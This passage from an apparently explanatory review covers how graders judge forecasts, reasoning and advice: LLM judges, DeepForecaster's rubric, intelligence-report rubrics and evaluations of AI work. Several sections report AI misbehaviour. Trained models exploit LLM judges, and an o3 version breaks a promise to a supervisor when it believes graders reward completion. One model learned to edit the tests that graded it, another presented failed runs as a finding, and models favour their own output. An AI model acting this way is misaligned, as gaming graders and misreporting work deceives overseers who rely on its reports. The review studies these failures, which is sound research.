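Rubrics didn't help much. The 14-billion-parameter judge received a separate rubric for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but models trained against it still learned to exploit it.

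Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to exploit a weakness that these smaller judges shared with gpt-oss-120b. The models earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which made the reasoning judges seem to solve the problem until the researchers read the answers. One model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

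A fresh judge therefore exposes only some gaming. The smaller judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may have led them to miss the same flaws. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this step, gpt-oss-120b detected the gaming. On ordinary answers, one of those judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as well as a judge that had learned from its reasoning (both about 0.86), so a test on ordinary answers would not have shown whether gpt-oss-120b would detect the gaming.

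The exploit fooled models but not the people who read the answers, whereas Wen's evaluators often couldn't tell that anything was wrong. Developers who use LLM judges should at least read a sample of the answers those judges score highly.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to please graders in two ways. It may pick up habits that happened to earn high grades, such as writing long answers, and keep them no matter who is reading. Or it may learn to work out what the grader wants and provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the second, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

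Asking a model whether it does this is unreliable, because it may recognise the question as a test. The researchers changed its beliefs instead. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

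grader gap = how often the first copy uses f − how often the second copy uses f

where the first copy believes that graders want f, and the second that users want it. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the user. Setting the two against each other matters, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might adopt it on the assumption that users shared it.

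The researchers applied this to several stages in the training of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its work only by using it. Some copies believed that graders reward completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while others believed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
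|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed that graders wanted honesty, so a test of its honesty could have been very misleading.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that cheating in training strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to alter the tests that graded it. On a simple choice of coding style, that version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The gap rose much less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

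A reward-seeking model might cite base rates for a grader who likes them and use vivid detail for one who doesn't. Replacing the grader would expose a model that had only learned habits, but a reward-seeking model could adapt once it worked out what the new grader wanted. Its chain of thought might not reveal that it was tailoring its answers. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which monitoring of the model's internal state found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

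The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, with a model that is now well behind the best. The invented documents may also have had side effects, such as drawing the model's attention to honesty. The study also doesn't show that grading the reasoning is worse than grading the result. The researchers suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, and Redwood's models learned to cheat on tests of whether their programs worked. But a model can't cheat on a forecast about the dockworkers by changing whether they strike, as it can cheat on a programming test by editing the test file.

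### What could prevent it

Whether training on grades teaches a model to persuade depends on what earns points. Suppose Mara's firm adds a reward for forecast outcomes, and each check improves the forecast enough to earn three extra points on average. A check now earns four points and an embellishment still earns two, so training favours checks. If the outcome reward added less than one point per check, training would still favour embellishments.

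A noisy reward can be better for training than a consistent but biased one. Rewards based on single outcomes depend heavily on luck, but luck helps different drafts on different questions, so its effect largely cancels out over thousands of questions. A grader's preference for length raises the scores of long drafts on every question, and more data won't remove that bias.

However, an outcome reward does not depend on whether the rationale is useful, so developers who want good rationales still have to grade the text. They can discourage embellishment by having the judge look up factual claims and deduct points for invented ones. This would have caught the made-up economic statistics in Wen's experiment, but it would miss a rationale that cites only true facts from one side unless the judge also searched for what was missing.

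Better judges should help too. The strongest judges in Tu's experiment used a weak model's reasoning to find its mistakes, and locking the evidence before scoring made small judges much steadier. But no study here has trained a model against judges that use either method, and Liu's experiments show that a judge's performance on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to what happens in training. The safest check is one that training never rewards, such as accuracy on a separate set of questions. Developers can track that accuracy and stop training if grades keep rising but accuracy doesn't.

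In the ACE accountability experiment, writing for raters did little harm to the hybrid group's own forecasts, which is some evidence that the two goals are compatible. But the group's members had only one season to learn what raters liked, and they made far fewer attempts than a language model does in training.

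## Do models trained on graded reasoning forecast better or worse?

Training a forecasting model on grades for its reasoning could teach it to earn high grades without forecasting better, or it could improve the forecasts if sound work is the easiest way to earn those grades. In the most direct test, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called DeepForecaster on such grades, without using the outcomes of the events. Its forecasts mostly became more accurate, but it's unclear how much of this came from better reasoning, and they didn't compare it with the same model trained on outcomes.

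### Why not just reward accurate forecasts?

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe three obstacles to training on outcomes. First, outcomes are noisy, and similar events are often rare. Second, events the model already knows about are of little use for training, which rules out much of the past. Third, a model can earn a good reward without reasoning well, because answering "no" whenever it is asked if an unusual event will happen is usually right, whereas a guess at the answer to a hard maths problem is almost always wrong.

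They suggest adding other reward signals, and grades from an LLM judge are an obvious candidate. A judge can grade a forecast as soon as it is written, while the outcome may not be known for months. A judge can also grade each stage of a long investigation, while the outcome gives only one result for the whole investigation.

### How DeepForecaster earns its grades

DeepForecaster started as Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It researches each question by searching the web and reading pages. After each line of research, it writes notes on its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, its past searches and what it still plans to check. The software then deletes everything else, and the model continues from the question and its notes. This shortens the text the model has to read and divides the investigation into segments.

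The judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, grades each segment using a rubric with five parts:

- **Search:** did the model look for information that could change the forecast, and stop when more searching added little?
- **Evidence:** are the sources reliable, current and independent of one another?
- **Inference:** does the reasoning separate facts from assumptions and consider evidence for the other side?
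- **Probability:** does the number follow from the evidence, and do changes to it match what the model has learned?
- **History:** do the notes preserve the evidence, conflicts and uncertainty without distorting them?

These grades cover the model's working, including its searches and notes, and not a rationale written for a reader. Each part has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. If U is the share of the available points that a segment earns, the reward is

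reward = U, if the segment has no serious violation

reward = −1, if it has one

Serious violations include inventing a fact, distorting the notes, drifting to a different event or date, and using a leaked outcome.

This penalty makes fabrication a bad bet even if the judge rarely notices it. Suppose a segment has earned 24 of 30 points, for a reward of 0.8, and an invented statistic would earn one more point. If the judge catches the invention with probability q, inventing the statistic pays only if

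(1 − q) × 0.833 − q > 0.8

which requires q to be below about 1.8%. A judge that missed 95% of inventions would still discourage them. The penalty does nothing about true but irrelevant facts, although the judge's instructions do say not to reward length, the number of searches or the use of the rubric's own vocabulary.

Chai and colleagues first trained the model on 4,730 example segments, after GLM-5.2 had removed investigations with invented facts and similar errors. They then used the rubric rewards to train it on 680 questions, with four attempts at each. The questions were still open, so the model couldn't look up the answers. They trained one version with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the rewards for the other attempts at the same question, and another with PPO, which compares it with a prediction from a separately trained network.

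### Did the forecasts improve?

Chai and colleagues tested the models on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and 126 that they took from the prediction market Polymarket, most of them about the next few days. They also applied the same rubric to the original Qwen3.6 without the segments or the example training, giving one grade to each whole investigation. The table shows Brier scores before and after the rubric rewards. (They report some of the Polymarket results relative to the market's own score, from which the Brier scores follow by subtraction.)

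| Version | Algorithm | ForecastBench, before → after | Polymarket, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With segments and example training | PPO | 0.192 → 0.151 | 0.162 → 0.147 |
| With segments and example training | GRPO | 0.192 → 0.176 | 0.162 → 0.160 |
| Without either | PPO | 0.198 → 0.197 | 0.221 → 0.238 |
| Without either | GRPO | 0.198 → 0.179 | 0.221 → 0.162 |

Scores improved in seven of the eight comparisons, though two of the improvements were tiny. This is evidence that a rubric can make forecasts more accurate, because we would have no reason to expect this pattern if the model had learned only to please the judge.

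The size of the benefit is much less certain. Chai and colleagues conclude that dividing the work into segments makes the rubric effective. That fits the PPO results, but GRPO reached almost the same scores without segments. Also, only the segmented design started from a model that had the example training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the segments.

The source of the improvement also differed between the two sets of questions. On Polymarket, the note-taking design alone lowered the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193, the example training lowered it further to 0.162, and the PPO rewards lowered it to 0.147. The rewards account for only about a fifth of the total gain on Polymarket, but nearly all of the gain on ForecastBench.

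Chai and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences. If we roughly assume that the gap between two versions' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.013 on Polymarket and 0.010 on ForecastBench. PPO's gain of 0.015 on Polymarket could then easily be due to chance, while its gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench probably isn't. The true uncertainty is larger because some questions have correlated outcomes, such as those about temperatures at different weather stations on the same day.

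On a third benchmark, FutureX, PPO barely changed the scores on multiple-choice questions, while GRPO raised the score on the harder of two levels from 67.9 to 73.5. PPO was therefore clearly better on one benchmark and clearly worse on another.

DeepForecaster also beat much larger models, including GPT-5.5, on Brier scores. That comparison is weak evidence about the rubric, because the larger models did not use the note-taking design and newer models have since overtaken them. The Polymarket prices scored 0.134, better than every model in the study.

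The most important missing comparison is with a version trained on outcomes. Many training questions had deadlines only three to seven days after the forecast, so waiting for the answers would have been practical. Another useful comparison would be with a version penalized for serious violations but given no points for quality. It would show whether the improvement came from rewarding good reasoning or only from penalizing fabrication.

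### What did the model learn?

The gain from the rubric rewards came from better probabilities, not from picking the right side more often. On Polymarket, the PPO version gave the correct outcome more than a 50% chance on 97 of the 126 questions, one fewer than before training. All 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were right, whereas the original Qwen3.6 was right only 77% of the time when it was more than 80% confident.

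This could reflect better reasoning about uncertainty, but the model may also have learned to rely more on market prices. The rubric gives credit for basing a probability on a past frequency, a market price or a breakdown into scenarios, and the judge's instructions explicitly permit market odds.

In one investigation, the GRPO version forecast whether the word "Leprechaun" would be spoken in an episode of the TV series *President Curtis*. It started at 4% because the word is uncommon. It then learned that a central character is half leprechaun, found a high price on Polymarket and raised its forecast to 95%, and the word was spoken. The character was good evidence without the price, so it's impossible to tell how much the price raised the forecast.

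Using a market price is sensible, and the model cited it openly, unlike Mara, who copied her strike forecast without saying so. But if training mainly taught the model to follow markets, the improvement would not carry over to questions without a market. Chai and colleagues could test this by blocking access to market prices, or by reporting separate results for the ForecastBench questions about weather and other data series.

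Another of their results makes it less clear why the rubric should help. They checked 150 investigations by leading models, covering 30 Polymarket questions, for errors such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without good reason. The models predicted the right outcome about as often in investigations with errors as in those without. Chai and colleagues take this as evidence that you can't identify bad reasoning from outcomes. It could equally mean that the errors made little difference to the forecasts, in which case penalising them wouldn't make a model more accurate.

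The check is too small to decide between these explanations. Even if half of the 150 investigations had errors, the check could have missed an accuracy difference of less than about 15 percentage points. Counting right and wrong picks also misses errors that make a probability too high or too low without moving it across 50%, and DeepForecaster's improvement was in its probabilities.

### Are there signs that it gamed the rubric?

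Chai and colleagues don't report a direct test for gaming, such as having people compare investigations from before and after training. On FutureX questions, the average investigation grew from 41,400 tokens (words or parts of words) to 47,100 after training with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO, although the judge had instructions not to reward length. The added length is weak evidence of gaming, because careful work may take more words, and the GRPO version, which wrote the most, also scored better than the PPO version on FutureX's multiple-choice questions.

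An example in the paper of an investigation using the note-taking design shows what a judge could miss. The question was whether the food company Campbell's would report quarterly earnings of more than $0.39 a share. The model's notes already gave this a 34% chance. The model then assumed that earnings would be centred on $0.39 with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 cents, calculated a 30–35% chance of $0.40 or more, and kept its forecast at 34%.

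But the question rounds earnings to the nearest cent, so $0.395 would be enough, and the chance on the model's own assumptions is about 42–43%. The rubric asks for a basis for the forecast, and the calculation looks like one, but the model may have produced it to justify a number it already had. A judge that checked only for a stated basis would accept it.

### What if the rubric is wrong?

Chai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for grading segments. They prove that a calibrated rubric gives the same average training signal as the final outcome, but with less noise. Calibrated has a demanding meaning here. If V is the final reward that a perfectly informed judge would expect at a given point, the grade for a segment must equal

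V after the segment − V before the segment

If the final reward is the negative Brier score, and a segment's research improves the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18, the segment's grade should be 0.03. A segment that finds nothing useful should get about zero, however tidy it is.

DeepForecaster's rubric grades the quality of a segment from 0 to 1, but Chai and colleagues did not fit the grades to accuracy. They describe the calibrated rubric as a theoretical target, so the proof is a reason to want such a rubric but is not evidence that theirs is calibrated.

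Their appendix extends the argument to imperfect rubrics. If b is the size of the error that the rubric adds to the training signal, the rubric still gives a more accurate signal than the outcome when

b < noise with outcomes − noise with a calibrated rubric

where noise means the standard deviation of the signal. However, this applies to a single update. Suppose the noise is 1 with outcomes and 0.5 with a calibrated rubric, and b is 0.3. The rubric wins on any one update, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. But noise averages out over many updates and a consistent bias doesn't. Over 100 similar updates, the error from outcomes would shrink to 0.1, while the rubric's would stay at about 0.3 if its entire error were a consistent bias. DeepForecaster's practice stage had 136 updates.

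The proof also covers only a fixed model. The rubric's error could grow during training as the model learns to earn points in ways that don't improve its forecasts.

UniPat AI (2026) says it designs its rubrics to track accuracy. Its press release about its forecasting model, EchoZ, describes grading the model's reasoning before the outcomes are known, using automatically selected criteria. According to Machine Heart's article *Echo*, language models propose criteria for each field, such as politics or sport. The company then refines the criteria so that ranking models by their graded reasoning matches their ranking by real outcomes as closely as possible. The politics rubric has 20 criteria, including whether the reasoning treats the absence of news as evidence.

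This is closer to what the proof requires, but, like the reasoning patterns in ACE, criteria that distinguish good forecasters from bad ones may not make a forecaster better. The selected criteria could also fit the ranking by chance. UniPat AI's leaderboard has 12 models, and if the company matched its criteria to a ranking of that size, the best of 100 worthless rubrics would typically correlate with it at about .7.

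EchoZ ranks first on that leaderboard with a rating of 1034.2, against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual scale for such ratings, a two-point lead means EchoZ would beat Gemini on about 50.3% of questions. UniPat AI built the leaderboard itself. The ranking also doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed, because it doesn't compare EchoZ with the same model trained another way.

### Models trained on outcomes alone

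In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b on about 7,000 questions about news events whose outcomes they already knew. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and wrote eight forecasts for each question. The reward for each forecast depended only on its probability and the outcome, and nobody graded the reasoning.

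They compared five rewards, all proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score for reporting its true belief. They tested each version on 965 other questions.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 363 |
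| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 2,692 |

All five versions improved, so training on noisy outcomes can improve a forecaster if there are enough of them. An improvement of 0.021 is worthwhile, since a constant forecast of 28%, roughly the share of these events that happened, would score about 0.20.

As with DeepForecaster, much of the gain came from better calibration. Training on the Brier score cut the gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often events happened from 0.110 to 0.057. The model improved much less at telling apart events that happened and events that didn't. Given one of each, it assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 75% of the time, up from about 72% before training.

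A model's text can grow for reasons unrelated to pleasing a judge, so greater length would not by itself show that DeepForecaster gamed its rubric. Training on outcomes, with no grader scoring the text, made some versions write much less and one write four times as much. The version that wrote the most also forecast worst of the five. Most of these results come from a single training run per reward, so the differences between the rewards may be partly luck.

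We can't tell from these results whether training on outcomes or grades works better, because the two studies used different models and questions, and only DeepForecaster could search the web. DeepForecaster trained on about a tenth as many questions, which fits the idea that a model can learn more from each question when a judge grades its reasoning. Only an experiment with the same model and questions could confirm this.

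### Good habits that nobody rewarded

Training on outcomes can also make a model's reasoning look better to a grader. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast whether an index of supply disruptions for a country or product would jump the next month. The reward again depended only on the outcome. An LLM judge then looked for six habits in the model's reasoning on 452 new questions.

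| Habit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Treats the problem statistically | 48% | 100% |
| Uses an explicit forecasting model | 25% | 96% |
| Links evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
| Combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |
| Revises an initial estimate | 33% | 100% |

This is encouraging for rubrics because several of these habits resemble those DeepForecaster's judge rewards. If rewarding accuracy makes a model use base rates, using base rates may be part of forecasting well, and rewarding it directly may help. But training could have produced the habits and the better forecasts separately.

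The Brier score improved from 0.143 to 0.079, but always forecasting the 15% rate from the training data would have scored 0.095, because such jumps are rare. A model could therefore have achieved about three-quarters of the improvement by ignoring the news and learning only how often jumps happen. This is a good example of the easy rewards that worry Lee and colleagues. The habit that changed least, linking evidence to the outcome, is also the one most closely tied to reading the news.

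The judge also recorded only whether the model showed a habit, not whether it applied the habit correctly. In one printed example, the index for waste products had just risen by 0.28, and the question was whether it would rise by more than 0.46 the next month. The trained model used what it called a random walk to predict another rise of 0.28. This was a mistake, because a simple random walk has no tendency to repeat its last step, but the answer would still count as using an explicit forecasting model.

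### Grading the forecast and the reasoning separately

A model can also produce more of what a reasoning grader looks for without forecasting better. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on past questions and let them search only for articles from before a simulated forecast date. In some conditions, the models also had to draw a causal graph, a diagram of dated events and how they affect one another.

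Once a question has resolved, a language model builds a reference graph of the events that led to the outcome. The researchers then score three things separately:

- **Outcome:** whether the forecast was right.
- **Evidence:** the share of the model's sources that also appear among those collected for the reference graph.
- **Reasoning:** the share of the five most important events in the reference graph that the model's own graph includes.

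They excluded questions that had opened before a model's training data ended, which left 525 combinations of model and question.

| What the model could do | Right answers | Key events included |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – |
| Draw a causal graph | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | – |
| Search and draw a causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |

Searching made the forecasts much more accurate. Adding a causal graph to the search gave graders more reasoning to assess, but the forecasts were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Chi and colleagues suggest that the models could find relevant events but struggled to turn them into a probability. If so, a rubric that grades only evidence and causal reasoning would not grade the step where models are weakest. DeepForecaster's rubric does grade that step, which may be one reason it worked.

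Correct forecasts had somewhat better reasoning scores than wrong ones. When models searched and drew a graph, correct forecasts included 10.8% of the key events, compared with 8.0% for wrong ones, and 62.6% of their sources matched the reference, compared with 48.0%. When models only searched, the difference in sources was small (63.7% compared with 61.5%). For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong forecasts with a graph had better sources than correct ones.

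Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked in the reference graphs. They rejected 23% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or didn't match its source, and left the rest unresolved.

Even a perfect reference graph would favour forecasts that turned out right, because it contains the events that led to the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster has excellent reasons to expect a dock strike, but a last-minute pay offer prevents it. The reference would include the offer, which the forecaster could not have known about, and might leave out the grievances that made a strike likely. The reasoning would then get a low score because of bad luck, the problem that grading reasoning was supposed to avoid.

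## What can graders tell about strategic advice whose outcome is never known?

If dockworkers accept a last-minute pay offer and don't strike, anyone who forecast a strike gets a bad Brier score. The adviser who recommended the offer is much harder to score, because nobody will learn whether the dockworkers would have gone on strike without it.

Suppose the offer costs the port's owner $3 million and a strike would cost $10 million. If p is the chance of a strike without the offer and q is the chance with it, the offer is worth making when

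10(p − q) > 3

The adviser puts p at 80% and q at 20%. If both estimates are right, the $3 million offer prevents an expected loss of $6 million. If p is really 40%, the offer prevents an expected loss of only $2 million, which is less than it costs, so the advice was bad. But once the owner has made the offer, the chance of a strike is 20% in both cases, so whether a strike follows is no evidence of whether p was 80% or 40%.

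This problem is worse than the luck that affects forecasts, because luck averages out over many questions. If a thousand port owners all took this advice, about 20% of them would see strikes whether p was 80% or 40%. They could learn which value was right only from similar ports whose owners made no offer.

Many strategic decisions allow no such comparison, because a company merges with a particular rival once or not at all. People may also disagree about the goal. One director might accept both of the adviser's probabilities and still oppose the offer because she thinks it will encourage other unions to threaten strikes. A grader who agrees with her will mark the memo down without disputing any of its facts.

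When the outcome is never known, graders have to rely mostly on the written argument. Karvetski and colleagues think most fields are in roughly this position, with no clear ground truth for whether a judgment was good, which is why they turned to forecasting tournaments. Several professions grade arguments even without that ground truth.

### Marking intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have an unusually formal system. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress called for standards of analytic tradecraft, and ICD 203 set out nine of them. As Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, list them, a report should:

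- describe the quality of its sources
- explain its uncertainty
- separate information from assumptions
- consider alternatives
- be relevant to its customer
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use visual material well

An office under the Director of National Intelligence grades reports with a detailed rubric based on this list.

A grader usually can't know whether a judgment is accurate. The rubric therefore sorts judgments into "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which Marcoci and colleagues scored as 0, 1 and 2. This seems to measure how firmly a report states its judgments, so a firm judgment that turned out to be wrong could get full marks for accuracy.

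*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that graders can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

*Better Together* tests the first assumption. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays spent two hours learning the rubric and agreeing on how to apply it. Over four days, each then graded the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard about changes from earlier judgments because these problems had no earlier reports.

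They measured agreement between raters as a reliability score from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual convention, but rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Dropping the standard on visual material raised the three-rater figure to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

Pairs of raters in ACE agreed about as well. The texts and raters differed too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign that a long official rubric and a training session produce much more agreement than a five-point scale.

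Afterwards, the raters complained about box-ticking. One thought the rubric rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", and another had seen a report score very well without answering the question. A third pointed out that a report could be marked "fair" for stating a probability without explaining it, while one that tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. This gives writers who know how the rubric works a reason to leave out explanations.

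These raters were not intelligence analysts. Experienced assessors might agree more, although real reports are harder to grade than answers to self-contained problems. Raters can also agree because they share a preference, such as a liking for headings. Marcoci and colleagues stress that agreement isn't validity, and they leave it to later research to find out whether highly rated reports reach correct conclusions.

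Critics of the directive doubt that its standards make analysis more accurate or add anything to what good analysts already did. According to National Intelligence University (2024), many of these critics still accept that the standards are better than what came before and improve the weakest analysis, if not the best. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it fits the tournament evidence, in which grades for reasoning identified weak forecasts much better than excellent ones.

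### Does a structured method improve the judgment?

Agencies also train analysts in structured techniques, which leave a record that a grader can inspect. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. After removing evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

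Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH in a half-day session and use it, and let the other half work however they liked.

The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. The researchers never specified his actual tribe, and didn't need to, because probability theory gives the best judgment from the evidence. If the traits are independent within each tribe, then

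chance of a tribe ∝ its share of the population × the chances of the man's 12 traits in that tribe

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The answer is 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda. This design gets round the missing outcome by comparing each judgment with what the evidence supports.

| | Used ACH | Used no set method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
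| Considered which evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how easily the conclusion would change | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Nobody graded these analyses for quality, but a reader with the ICD 203 rubric would probably have preferred the ACH group's. Analysts in that group covered more of the evidence, weighed its usefulness and tested their own conclusions, but they were no better at finding the answer.

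Calculating from the 12 traits alone, without the population shares, makes the Acanda the most likely tribe at 36%, followed by the Conda at 33%. Including the shares lowers the Acanda to 8%, because they are only 5% of the population while the Conda are 30%. ACH has no step for base rates, and a grader who marked only the steps an analyst had completed wouldn't notice the omission. Knowing to use the shares wasn't enough, since thirteen analysts in the other group used them but only eight in that group chose the Conda.

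In a separate paper on the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the probabilities that analysts gave each tribe. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, compared with 0.33 for numbers chosen at random. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.02 reduction in error with ACH to a 0.11 increase, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

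ACH did improve analysts' judgment of which evidence was useful. Their ratings of how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe correlated with the traits' true usefulness at .68 in the ACH group and .17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, the analysts who judged usefulness best were not noticeably more accurate about the tribe. They could explain which evidence mattered but could not turn it into a probability, much like the AI models that found relevant events and drew causal graphs but forecast no better.

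Many analysts also gave four probabilities that should have added up to 100% but didn't. The totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Mandel and colleagues reduced the error without needing better arguments from the analysts. Making the smallest adjustments that brought each analyst's numbers to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted numbers brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging would have occurred even with random numbers, because averaging pulls extreme guesses towards the middle. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it can't do for random numbers.

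Defenders of ACH could object that most analysts in the experiment didn't use the method as its inventor intended. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as instructed, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. People seem to find the method hard to follow elsewhere too. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants also failed to apply it properly, although they showed no bias against the suspect with or without it.

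Following the instructions exactly might not have helped, because the scoring rule doesn't count evidence in a hypothesis's favour. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while another has three zeros, a +1 and a −1. ACH ranks the second higher because its only negative rating is −1 rather than −2.

A stronger objection is that the task suits calculation, whereas Heuer designed ACH for confusing evidence that doesn't come with percentages. ACH may help more with that kind of evidence, but nobody can say what the best judgment was in those cases, so its reputation depends largely on how sensible it looks.

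### Stock recommendations and the arguments for them

Stock analysts' advice is unusually easy to check. One investor's decision to buy a share hardly affects its price, so anyone can later look up what the money would have earned elsewhere.

Bradshaw (2002), in *The Use of Target Prices to Justify Sell-Side Analysts' Stock Recommendations*, examined the reasons given in 103 reports. Analysts were more likely to quote a target price, meaning the price they expected the share to reach, when their recommendation was favourable. They may have decided to recommend the share first and then looked for a number to support it, or they may have started with a high valuation, which led to both a favourable recommendation and a target worth quoting. The finished report looks the same in both cases.

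*Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports* (Asquith, Mikhail and Au, 2005) catalogued the arguments in more than 1,000 reports by leading US analysts. Share prices moved further when a report gave stronger justifications, even after the researchers accounted for changes in its forecasts and recommendation. Lv's much larger study of report text, described earlier, had a similar result. Investors have money at stake, so their reaction is a more serious grade than a mark out of five, but it still measures how persuasive the report is.

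Asquith and colleagues also checked the target prices against later share prices, which are public. Shares reached slightly more than half of the targets within a year, and the valuation method an analyst described had no relation to accuracy.

### When the adviser is an AI model

AI models now write research plans, market analyses and policy memos, and organisations often have to judge their quality by reading them. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work, including planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

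One of their failures would be easy to miss in a finished memo. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the write-up would have seen a clear claim supported by data, and would have had to inspect the experiment's set-up to find the mistake.

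In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, so benchmarks were a poor guide to which model did better work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings.

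They also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters more for strategic advice than for forecasts. If a firm asks a model to compare a strategy memo the model wrote with one by an employee, and the model wrongly prefers its own, no later outcome will reveal the mistake. Using a more capable model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased.

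Epoch's standard is a human judgment, and human graders often disagree about professional work. In GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and human work products, two people agreed on which product was better only 70% of the time, according to the newsletter Justified Posteriors. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If one product in each pair really is better, and graders make independent mistakes at the same rate, 70% agreement means that each grader picks the better one about 82% of the time. If graders disagree because their tastes differ, neither product may be better.

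Research advice is a useful middle case because someone can carry it out and measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 propose ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of a language model. Benchmarks showed which proposals worked. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the agents' results.

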